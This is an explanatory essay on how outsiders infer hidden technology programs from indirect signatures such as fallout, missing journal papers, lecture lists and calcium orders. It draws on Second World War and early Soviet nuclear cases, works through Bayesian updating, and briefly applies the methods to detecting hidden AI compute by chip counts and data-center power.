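# Inferring Hidden Technology Programs from Indirect Signatures

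## What a secret program leaves for outsiders to see

A government that builds a weapon in secret has to buy materials, put up buildings, draw electricity and take scientists away from their ordinary work. Outsiders can notice these activities and infer the weapon from them. Intelligence services have worked this way since the Second World War, mostly against nuclear programs. Researchers have begun to ask whether the same methods would expose a company or state hiding an advance in artificial intelligence.

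The results have been uneven, sometimes within a single case. The Soviet Union secretly exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters. The United States needed about three weeks of further flights and laboratory analysis to confirm that the debris came from a bomb, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Yet declassified papers that William Burr (2009) edited for the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, show that American analysts had still been giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, almost four years too late.

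A signature is an observable side effect of an activity from which outsiders can infer the activity. The debris was one, and a factory's power line, a gap in a physics journal, or an odd order for a rare metal can be one too. States collect some signatures by national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intercepts, used without the other side's cooperation. Open-source intelligence is inference from public material such as journals, permits, trade records and commercial satellite images, and anyone with patience can practice it.

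An observer can infer a program that does not exist, which is a false positive, or miss one that does, a false negative. Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War estimates in American, British and German archives. He wrote in 2018 in Good Authority, a political science site, that American and British agencies had judged foreign nuclear programs correctly well over 90 percent of the time. He also found that since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates.

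That 90 percent is hard to interpret without a base rate, meaning how common something is before considering any particular evidence. Few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, so an analyst who answered "no program" every time would also score well but miss every bomb. Base rates matter just as much for alarms. The American detection network had raised 111 alerts before the one in September 1949, and all 111 had natural causes such as earthquakes.

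People who run secret programs also try to shape what outsiders see, by hiding real signatures (denial) and producing misleading ones (deception). James Bruce, a former CIA analyst, notes in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (2020) that deceivers can use "even true but tailored information". He describes deep underground command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, which the Soviet Union disguised to look like research facilities in overhead photographs. American cameras had recorded the sites all along, but analysts misidentified them until the early 1980s, when a US Air Force group worked out their purpose by comparing ten years of images.

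### Four questions

An observer may want to know whether a program exists, where it is, how large it is, or how close it is to success, and one sign rarely answers all four questions. The 1949 debris proved that a Soviet program existed and had succeeded, and chemists could tell that the bomb contained plutonium. But the debris did not show where the factories were or how many weapons there were. The photographs of Chekhov and Sharapovo gave analysts the exact locations but misled them about what was there.

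Outsiders can also be right that a secret program exists but badly wrong about how close it is to succeeding, as American analysts were in 1949 about the Soviet atomic bomb.

Bollfrass found that the larger and more complex a nuclear program was, the less accurate the estimates of it were, even though a larger program sheds more signatures. Estimates of programs that relied heavily on imports were also less accurate, though trade leaves records. He explains the effect of size by arguing that collecting more information does not make up for the difficulty of tracking something complicated. Many signatures may be enough to establish that a program exists without showing how far it has progressed.

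### How much a sign should change the estimate

Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century English clergyman, gives the arithmetic for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which set the probability that something is true against the probability that it is false. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. If H is the hypothesis that a program exists and E is a piece of evidence, then

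$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the program exists than if it does not. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's trials of the method, wrote the rule in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* as R = PL, where R is the revised odds, P is the prior odds and L is the likelihood ratio. Under this rule, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however alarming it looks.

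Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that a hypothetical country has a secret bomb program at 10 percent. Then the country's physicists stop publishing on nuclear fission. Assume this silence has probability 0.9 if there is a program and 0.3 if there is not, since a war or a budget cut can also stop publication. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. Odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, and the estimate rises from 10 to 25 percent. The country is still three times as likely to have no program as to have one.

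Next the observer learns that the country has bought a large quantity of uranium oxide. Suppose such a purchase has a probability of 0.5 with a program and 0.05 without one, a likelihood ratio of 10. If the purchase is independent of the silence, odds of 1 to 3 become 10 to 3, a probability of about 77 percent.

The result depends heavily on the prior. The same two signs would raise a prior of 1 percent only to 23 percent, and a prior of 50 percent to 97 percent.

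Multiplying by 10 is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that under each hypothesis the purchase is equally probable whether or not the journals have gone quiet. Suppose instead that in a country without a bomb program both signs come from a general mobilization for war, in which the government censors research and stockpiles every scarce metal. Such a country never makes the purchase while its journals are still publishing, so the whole 5 percent chance of a purchase falls within the 30 percent chance that the journals are silent. The chance of seeing both signs without a program is therefore 0.05, rather than the 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 calculated by assuming independence. With a program, if the signs stay independent, the chance of both is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 9, and the prior odds of 1 to 9 become even. The probability of a program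 is then 50 percent, whereas an observer who assumed independence would calculate 77 percent.

In the extreme case, the second sign is just another report of the first. If a second professor notices the same empty journals, the likelihood ratio of that report is about 1 and the estimate stays at 25 percent. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes how CIA analysts handled this problem in 1967, when they replayed the evidence from before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They treated several reports of one event as a single item. Their odds against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba started at ten to one, fell to three to one by mid-September 1962, and were even by the end of the first week of October. Zlotnick acknowledged that merging the reports left few items, so the starting odds, which were partly intuition, strongly influenced the result.

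Analysts working without the formula tend to make the opposite mistake and revise their estimates too little. In experiments at the University of Michigan that Zlotnick recounts, people judged pieces of evidence in invented war scenarios one at a time. When those judgments implied odds of 19 to 1 in favor of war, people typically estimated the odds at 2 to 1.

Real evidence is often much weaker than the invented purchase. Nicholas Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, which describes the CIA's use of the method on the Middle East in the 1970s, works through a radio report in which Israel's finance minister called the economy one "of war and scarcity". An analyst might give that remark a probability of 0.99 if Israel was planning an attack and 0.80 if it was not. The remark would then raise the probability of a planned attack from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

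Schweitzer also discusses evidence that fails to appear. Denial matters most here, as the invented country shows. Suppose no relevant papers appear in the journals, the estimated chance of a program is 25 percent, and the observer looks for the uranium purchase and finds none. If half of all programs would have revealed such a purchase, the estimate should fall to about 15 percent. If denial is so good that only one program in ten would have revealed it, the estimate should fall only to 24 percent. Observers can easily be reassured by finding nothing, even though it is barely evidence at all against a competent concealer.

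### Two routes to a bomb

Most of the historical cases concern atomic bombs, which need a material whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction. The two commonly used are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, where the number is the total of particles in the nucleus. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction.

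Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. A typical power reactor uses fuel at 3.5 to 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is usually 90 percent or more. Uranium-235 is almost identical chemically to the heavier uranium-238, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross a little faster. Calutrons fire charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply. Centrifuges spin the gas so that the heavier molecules crowd toward the wall. Diffusion plants and calutrons use enormous amounts of electricity, and centrifuges use far less.

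Plutonium is made in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over several days. Workers then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, which is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements. But the used fuel is full of fission products, the radioactive elements left when uranium or plutonium atoms split, so the extraction plant needs heavy shielding and remote handling. An observer looking for a plutonium program would therefore watch for a reactor, the heat it gives off, and a heavily shielded chemical plant.

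The United States took both routes at once during the war. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes three enrichment methods running in parallel at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a complex of reactors and separation plants at Hanford, Washington. Oak Ridge had grown to about 75,000 people by 1945. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, had about 6,000. Even at this scale, the project did not have enough material for the first bombs until mid-1945.

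Producing the nuclear material is the bottleneck in a weapons program, so it is also the step that most exposes the program. In *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report to the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment judged that this step gave outsiders their best opportunity to detect a secret program. It added that outsiders had still missed a large part of Iraq's program, and that modern centrifuge plants could be small enough to be hard to detect from a distance.

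### What it takes to train an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

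Specialized chips do the arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call them "the fundamental substrate" of AI development in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of ways to check compliance with AI treaties. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of that rate, 100,000 H100s would need about 145 days to reach the Grok 4 figure, and twice as many would need half the time. A chip count therefore puts an upper limit on what a developer could train in a given period, but doesn't show what it did train.

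The maximum amount of AI training a single data center can do has risen fast. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size every month.

Developers house the chips in data centers, large buildings with a heavy electrical supply. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so the buildings also need heavy cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can physically detect such a site by its distinctive buildings and its power consumption. They equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. At the top of the scale, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site at New Carlisle, which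 Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average.

Converting power into computing capacity also introduces error, because chips keep becoming more energy-efficient. The figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* imply that OpenAI needed about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and about 1.1 two years later. An observer who applied the older ratio to the newer fleet would have underestimated its computing capacity by about 40 percent.

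The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most states from running an enrichment plant outside international inspection, so discovering such a plant is strong evidence of a weapons program. A data center, by contrast, is an ordinary business asset, and the leading AI companies advertise theirs. Rivals might still miss a hidden lead, an advantage in AI capability whose existence or size they do not know. It could rest on an unreleased model that its developer uses or tests internally. Power readings are of limited use in detecting one. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest single training run at a little over 100 megawatts, about a tenth of the capacity at New Carlisle. The rest of such a site might be training other models, running experiments or answering customers' questions, and the total power draw could be the same in each case.

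## Physics journals and lecture lists in the Second World War

Before the war, anyone with a good library could follow nuclear physics through its journals. In 1942 a Soviet air force lieutenant noticed that American papers on uranium had stopped, and correctly inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. British physicists saw that their German colleagues were still publishing and teaching much as usual, and correctly inferred that Germany had no large bomb project. German physicists could also have noticed the gap in the American journals, but they drew no conclusion from it.

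### How uranium disappeared from the journals

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. If each fission released more neutrons, they might split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the possibility of a hugely destructive bomb was common knowledge in 1939, though nuclear physicists thought that building one would be left to the next generation. In January 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton published a review of about a hundred papers on fission, so many that a later halt in publication would be noticeable.

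Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and wanted to keep research results on them from Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs his campaign from letters and interviews. In January 1939 Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, who answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that chain reactions might lead to bombs and that a cable asking for secrecy might come later. Joliot's team did not reply.

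By mid-March both groups had found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have the journal hold them. Szilard's circle proposed a pact to laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Authors would keep submitting papers to establish who had been first, but editors would delay printing them and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to support it.

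Joliot refused in early April. His team doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and research money to whoever broke it. They had also read in an American news release that the Washington group had already announced the main result, which was false. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits that paper with setting off official uranium research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

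When war began in September 1939, British, French and German scientists started withholding work on fission and other subjects of possible military use. The United States was neutral, and its physicists kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard held back a paper of his own on reactors, then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement he had made with Herbert Anderson. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and Anderson had found that carbon absorbs extremely few. Fermi lost his temper at the request, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually took Szilard's side.

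German physicists measured carbon for themselves later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They committed instead to heavy water, in which a rare heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks the American figure might conceivably have corrected their mistake. Its absence also affected what Allied intelligence later looked for, since a German reactor now depended on a material that very few plants made.

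American physicists began withholding fission research systematically in June 1940. On the 15th the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already organizing a system to review papers. As chairman of a uranium subcommittee at the National Research Council, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks, without government involvement, the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

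When John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, released the journal's withheld papers in 1946, his list had only 18 items, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two of them, submitted in January and March 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium.

Accounts differ on when the gap began. Hahn said in 1945 that it began in January 1940. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates it to the end of 1940. Breit's letters to the editors point to the summer of 1940, as does *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a Russian institute's history of its part in the Soviet bomb.

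### What Georgy Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov, a young physicist in Leningrad, and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron hitting them, a process called spontaneous fission. The *Physical Review* printed their short announcement that July, just as Breit's committee was stopping Americans from publishing on fission. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet nuclear research almost stopped and Flerov trained to service military aircraft.

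Early in 1942 Flerov's unit was at Voronezh, near the front. The university had moved east but left its library behind, as the historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Flerov searched the American physics journals there for responses to his discovery, but found none, and no other papers on fission either. The names of the leading nuclear physicists had also disappeared from the journals, so they had not simply changed subject.

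These absences ruled out a mere change in fashion, because the topic's best-known authors would then have been publishing on something else. They also ruled out an interruption in the library's journal deliveries, since Flerov would then have found no recent issues. The lack of any response to spontaneous fission was a more personal clue. It was a new kind of radioactivity, so Flerov could reasonably expect other laboratories to repeat the experiment or dispute it.

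Flerov had been arguing for bomb research before he noticed that fission papers had disappeared from the journals. In late December 1941 he went to Kazan and spoke to Abram Ioffe, Pyotr Kapitsa and other physicists about fast-neutron chain reactions, according to *Georgy Nikolaevich Flerov*, a profile by JINR, the Dubna institute he helped found. He also sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb, but got no reply. The missing papers gave him a new argument, that other countries were already working on a bomb.

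Flerov put it to the authorities in a series of letters. One went to Sergei Kaftanov, who handled science for the State Defense Committee, the small group that ran the Soviet war effort. Flerov told him that the first state to build a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to ask for a meeting on nuclear research. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning in that letter that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home. The museum adds that Stalin may never have seen the letter.

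### How much the letters mattered

The archives show that Soviet spies' reports came before Flerov's letter and were far more detailed. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II*, a journal article, instead repeats the popular story that Stalin distrusted the reports until the letter changed his mind.

Zhang's study of Soviet atomic intelligence, *Роль разведки в создании первых образцов советского ядерного оружия* (2023), lists several reports that reached Moscow from military intelligence and the NKVD, the security police, between July and early October 1941. They described meetings of the British uranium committee, its estimates of a bomb's power and critical mass (the smallest amount of uranium that would sustain the explosion), and a decision to start on a plant. Dyakov and Gurevich confirm that by October 1941 Soviet intelligence had the text of one of the two reports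 by the MAUD Committee, the British body that had studied whether a bomb was possible. Flerov opened the journals in Voronezh only some months later. He could infer from them that a program probably existed, but not what method it was using or how far it had got.

The reports had little effect at first because few people saw them. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the NKVD, declined to set up a panel of physicists to assess them. Zhang attributes this to fear of causing trouble with Britain. Beria's staff drafted a memorandum for Stalin in March 1942, but according to Zhang it went to him only on 6 October. In May 1942, military intelligence began asking the Academy of Sciences whether foreign work on a bomb was plausible. The Academy, which had not seen the agencies' evidence, replied that it had no information on nuclear physics abroad and thought military use during the war unlikely.

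Flerov's letters avoided this obstacle, and at least one reached Kaftanov, who had visited Hahn's Berlin laboratory before the invasion and understood the subject. Zhang reports that in the spring of 1942 Kaftanov also obtained a captured German general's notebook containing calculations for an atomic bomb, and told Stalin about it. On 5 June a government commission approved recalling Flerov and other physicists from the army. Kaftanov and Ioffe then drafted an order to restart uranium research. It went to Stalin on 27 September and took effect the next day, eight days before Beria's memorandum was sent. The order gave the Academy until 1 April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb was possible.

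On these dates, the order came before Beria's summary. Flerov may therefore have influenced it, but it is hard to say how much. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy on the committee, backed the order and already knew some of the foreign intelligence. Zhang also says the letter reached Kaftanov only in the autumn (calling its writer "Krylov", apparently by mistake), which would leave at most a few weeks for it to have any effect.

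Letters from physicists had failed before. In February 1941 Victor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, wrote to the defense commissar asking for a special uranium laboratory. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) relied on published research, most of it foreign, and described uranium-235 as a likely explosive of unprecedented power. Leading Moscow scientists opposed the idea, and the government did not start a program. By the time Flerov wrote, officials also had signs that Britain and Germany were working on one. At most, the record supports the claim that Flerov's letter helped persuade one well-placed official who was already inclined to listen.

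The Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail* credits both the scientists' prodding and the intelligence reports for the decision to start what it calls a small-scale program. Stalin made the bomb a high-priority industrial project only after Hiroshima, in August 1945, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

### The same gap, seen from Germany

German physicists were better placed than Flerov to notice the missing papers. Hahn had discovered fission, and many of the people who had stopped publishing were former colleagues. After the war Britain held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. In one, Hahn remarked that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, finds no sign that Hahn or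 the others had drawn any conclusion from this at the time. When they heard the news of Hiroshima, they did not believe it at first.

The Germans probably missed the signs of the Allied bomb program more because of a strong prior belief than because of poor observation. By 1942 they had concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They also believed that their own reactor research was ahead of everyone's.

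In February 1945, J. Edgar Hoover reported that a radio station run by the FBI, which the Germans believed was their own agent's, had received a list of questions from Germany early that year. The Germans asked where the United States was making heavy water, which laboratories used large quantities of uranium, and how workers shielded themselves, but they didn't ask about enrichment. The United States had by then built reactors at Hanford that used carbon rather than heavy water as the moderator, so whoever asked about heavy water knew little about the American program.

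The Americans also tried to mislead. Robert Norris, biographer of the Manhattan Project's head, General Leslie Groves, describes one attempt in a comment on Wellerstein's article. In June 1944, security officers wanted captured German agents to report that America was doing no atomic work. Groves overruled them and had the message name a few people at a few universities, none connected to the project, because a small academic effort would be more believable than no effort at all. Wellerstein replied that a well-coordinated enemy would have asked where Fermi was.

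### German physicists at their usual posts

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, had strong reasons to fear a German bomb. In the spring of 1940 he and Otto Frisch had worked out that it was possible to separate enough uranium-235 for one, and German physicists could do the same calculation, so he began reading what they published. He recalled in his memoir *Bird of Passage* (1985) that the German physics journal *Physikalische Zeitschrift* still printed the lecture courses each university was offering. Most of the physicists he knew of were in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects.

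The lists were informative because a large bomb project needs many physicists, and a country has a limited number of them. Los Alamos drew heavily on university physics departments. A German project on a similar scale would have left professors missing from the lists, courses canceled, and junior staff covering for their seniors. A few such changes could have had many causes in wartime, so Peierls looked for widespread disruption, and he found none.

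Soviet officials read some of the same material differently. In September 1943 Moscow received a 1942 volume of the *Physikalische Zeitschrift* containing a series of articles on neutron research. According to Zhang, it showed that Germany had excellent nuclear scientists in reserve. It did, but it also showed that those scientists were still publishing in a field where Breit's committee had been restricting American publication since 1940.

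British intelligence also had human sources, such as Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who spied from inside Germany while working for the scientific publisher Springer. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, writes that by the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. They found Werner Heisenberg, its best-known physicist, too easy to follow, and they saw no sign of industrial construction on the scale a bomb would need.

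The lecture lists were good evidence against a German program big enough to produce a bomb during the war, but weak evidence against a small one, because a professor can give lectures and still spend most of the week on secret research. Germany did have a uranium program, and Heisenberg worked on its reactors while keeping up much of an ordinary academic life.

### Heavy water, rivers and air

Heavy water was the most alarming physical sign. Germany got it from the Vemork plant in occupied Norway and had no obvious use for large amounts of it except in a reactor. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) reports that a senior Norwegian at the plant told the British where the heavy water was going. By the summer of 1942, all of it was being sent to a physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig.

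Two addresses are too little evidence for Military History Now's conclusion that the German work was still experimental, or for its argument that sharing this information might have prevented the atomic age. Small deliveries to laboratories are consistent with an early-stage program, but a successful reactor project would also begin with them. The British were not reassured, and sent commandos to attack the plant in November 1942. That raid failed, but the Norwegian saboteurs they sent in February 1943 wrecked the heavy-water equipment. Heavy-water deliveries also could not reveal anything about enrichment, which does not need heavy water.

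American scientists looked for physical traces of a working reactor. Luis Alvarez proposed searching the air for xenon-133, a gaseous fission product that can escape when workers dissolve used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. Xenon is difficult to trap because it hardly reacts with anything, and xenon-133's half-life of about five days gives it time to drift some distance. American bombers carrying collection equipment flew over Germany in the autumn of 1944 and found no xenon-133.

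A large reactor also needs cooling, and river water that passes through one can pick up radioactivity. American scientists therefore tested samples from German rivers. Priscilla McMillan recalled in a comment on Wellerstein's 2015 article that Philip Morrison, a Manhattan Project physicist, did some of this analysis in a small office next to Groves's in Washington. He found no sign of a bomb project.

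Both tests would have missed a uranium enrichment plant, since enrichment splits no atoms and so makes neither xenon nor radioactive cooling water. They could also have missed a reactor still under construction. But their negative results made a large, working plutonium program much less likely, and those results did not depend on what German physicists chose to publish or teach.

### Why Washington worried for longer

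American scientists had started from a much higher estimate. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein notes that Compton had no access to intelligence on Germany. He assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans and had started earlier. His fear appears to have been genuine, but it also supported his case for a faster American program. At about the same time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb was not worth the effort.

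An observer who started with a higher estimate of the chance of a crash program could have stayed worried after reading the same lecture lists that reassured the British. Suppose the lists would look normal 10 percent of the time if there were a crash program and 80 percent of the time if there were not. After seeing normal lists, an observer who began at 50 percent would drop to 11 percent, while one who began at 90 percent would drop only to 53 percent.

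In a January 1944 letter to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, Groves agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely but called the British evidence "indirect and negative". According to repeated reports, Germany had enough raw material, and its scientists had taken an early interest in the problem. Groves wanted both accounted for before he would rule out a German bomb. If the Allies had ruled it out wrongly, they could have lost a city. Continuing to worry did them little harm, since they were building their own bomb anyway. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because he could use the possibility of a German bomb to justify almost anything.

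Others in Washington relaxed sooner. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress in February 1944 that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense.

Groves wanted investigators on site, so teams of soldiers and scientists from the Alsos mission followed the Allied armies through Europe, seizing laboratories, documents and eventually physicists. In November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from captured papers, interviews and river samples that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon, and he called the German effort "small-time stuff".

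In late 1944 Moe Berg, a former baseball player working for American intelligence, carried a gun to a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich. Berg did not think Heisenberg was building a bomb, but Wellerstein doubts that one man's impression could have convinced Groves. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when Alsos held the German scientists and their materials. The British had reached the right conclusion more than a year earlier, mostly from indirect evidence.

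### Silence and ordinary activity as evidence

Flerov was right about the Americans, but the same reasoning would have given the wrong answer about his own country. Soviet work on fission largely stopped in the summer of 1941 because physicists went to the front or to urgent military jobs. Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton had submitted the second half of a long review to a journal that year, with a correct estimate of the critical mass, but it did not appear until 1983. An American reading Soviet journals in early 1942 would have found no papers on fission and nothing by the leading authors in the field. That reader would have been wrong to infer a bomb program, because Stalin had not yet authorized one.

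Missing names are ambiguous for the same reason. McMillan, whose neptunium letter had caused the protests of June 1940, left Berkeley that November to work on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many other nuclear physicists also went there to work on radar. Anyone who assumed they were building a bomb would have correctly inferred that their work was secret and military but misidentified the project.

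Slow delivery can also look like silence. Even before the war, Western results reached Soviet physicists late, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. Scientists have also long withheld results to keep competitors from getting ahead, as AI companies do now. In January 1939 Szilard learned of a telegram from Paris saying that Joliot's experiments were secret, and he took this to mean fission. Joliot was about to work on fission, but Weart found that he had probably not started when the telegram's recipient was in Paris. It is still unclear what the telegram referred to.

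Ordinary activity has fewer explanations than silence does. A government can easily silence a field, and Breit did so in a few weeks by writing letters. But keeping a country's best physicists visibly at their normal work takes them away from the secret project. Printing false lecture lists would be easier, but students and visitors from neutral countries would notice an absent professor. Full lecture halls could therefore count as evidence against a German bomb, even though British intelligence could not see inside most German laboratories.

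The value of physics journals and lecture lists as evidence of a hidden project depends on how many people the project needs. Kurchatov's Laboratory No. 2, which became the center of the Soviet bomb effort, had about 100 people in 1944, including support staff, so Soviet lecture lists would probably have looked much the same without it.

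## Following calcium and German chemists to the Soviet bomb, 1946–1949

After the war, American analysts hoped to follow Soviet nuclear research through published papers, but Soviet secrecy soon made that impossible. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, found that by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. But the bomb project needed hundreds of tons of very pure uranium metal, and it ordered calcium, which was essential for making the metal, from a factory in occupied Germany that Western intelligence could reach.

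In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, came forward in Berlin. His plant, which had belonged to the chemical company I. G. Farben, had just started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Every afternoon trucks took the calcium to Berlin in boxes labeled for Zaporozhe in Ukraine. He believed the calcium was a "slowing agent" used in making atomic explosives.

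He was wrong about how it worked but right that it was for a bomb. Henry Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes what happened when the tip reached the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence section, where Lowenhaupt was an analyst. The section moved into the CIA's predecessor early in 1947. The section's staff already knew that a Berlin company, Auergesellschaft, had used calcium to make uranium metal for the German wartime project. They also knew that its uranium specialist, Nikolaus Riehl, had gone to the Soviet Union with his research team and offered to make uranium there.

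### Why uranium metal needs distilled calcium

Refiners extract uranium from ore as an oxide, which they can convert to a fluoride. To get the metal, they heat either compound with another metal that binds oxygen or fluorine more strongly than uranium does. Calcium does this well, but its impurities can end up in the uranium. The worst is boron, which absorbs neutrons so readily that a minute amount can stop a reactor's chain reaction. The usual way of making calcium, by passing a current through molten calcium chloride, left too many impurities. Bitterfeld therefore had to distill the calcium, boiling it in a vacuum and collecting the purer metal that condensed.

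The section took the question to Frank Spedding, a uranium metallurgist at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa. Spedding explained that the United States normally used magnesium, which was cheaper. Calcium produced poor metal from uranium oxide but excellent metal from uranium fluoride, provided the calcium had been distilled first.

### Who else might want it

By mid-January 1947 the section had confirmed the tip and learned that the Soviet authorities wanted 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. To judge how likely such an order would be without a bomb program, the analysts looked for other customers. Interviewers questioned engineers who had left Bitterfeld, an American officer asked domestic manufacturers about their sales, and British intelligence surveyed users in Britain and on the Continent.

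During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons of calcium a month, only 95 percent pure, for companies that used it to remove the last oxygen and nitrogen from radio tubes. The plant had also made about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railroad bearings, and the German navy and air force had bought a calcium compound for inflating balloons. In the United States, non-atomic customers took only 3 to 5 tons a year. The Soviet order was for 360 tons a year, six times what the German tube makers had used and at least 70 times American non-atomic use.

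Steury gives 3 to 5 tons as total American production, which makes the contrast look even greater than it was. Lowenhaupt's figure leaves out atomic uses, and the larger of the two American producers was selling most of its calcium to the Atomic Energy Commission.

A new industrial process might conceivably have explained the quantity of calcium, but the purity requirements were much harder to explain. In November 1946 Bitterfeld received a specification that limited each impurity according to how strongly it absorbs neutrons. The Soviets eventually required less than one part per million of boron or cadmium. Makers of radio tubes or bearings have no reason to care about neutron absorption, so these requirements were far more likely if the calcium was for a nuclear program than if it was for ordinary industry. Late in 1947 Spedding analyzed samples that a former Bitterfeld engineer had given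 to American intelligence, and found the distilled calcium good enough for American reactors.

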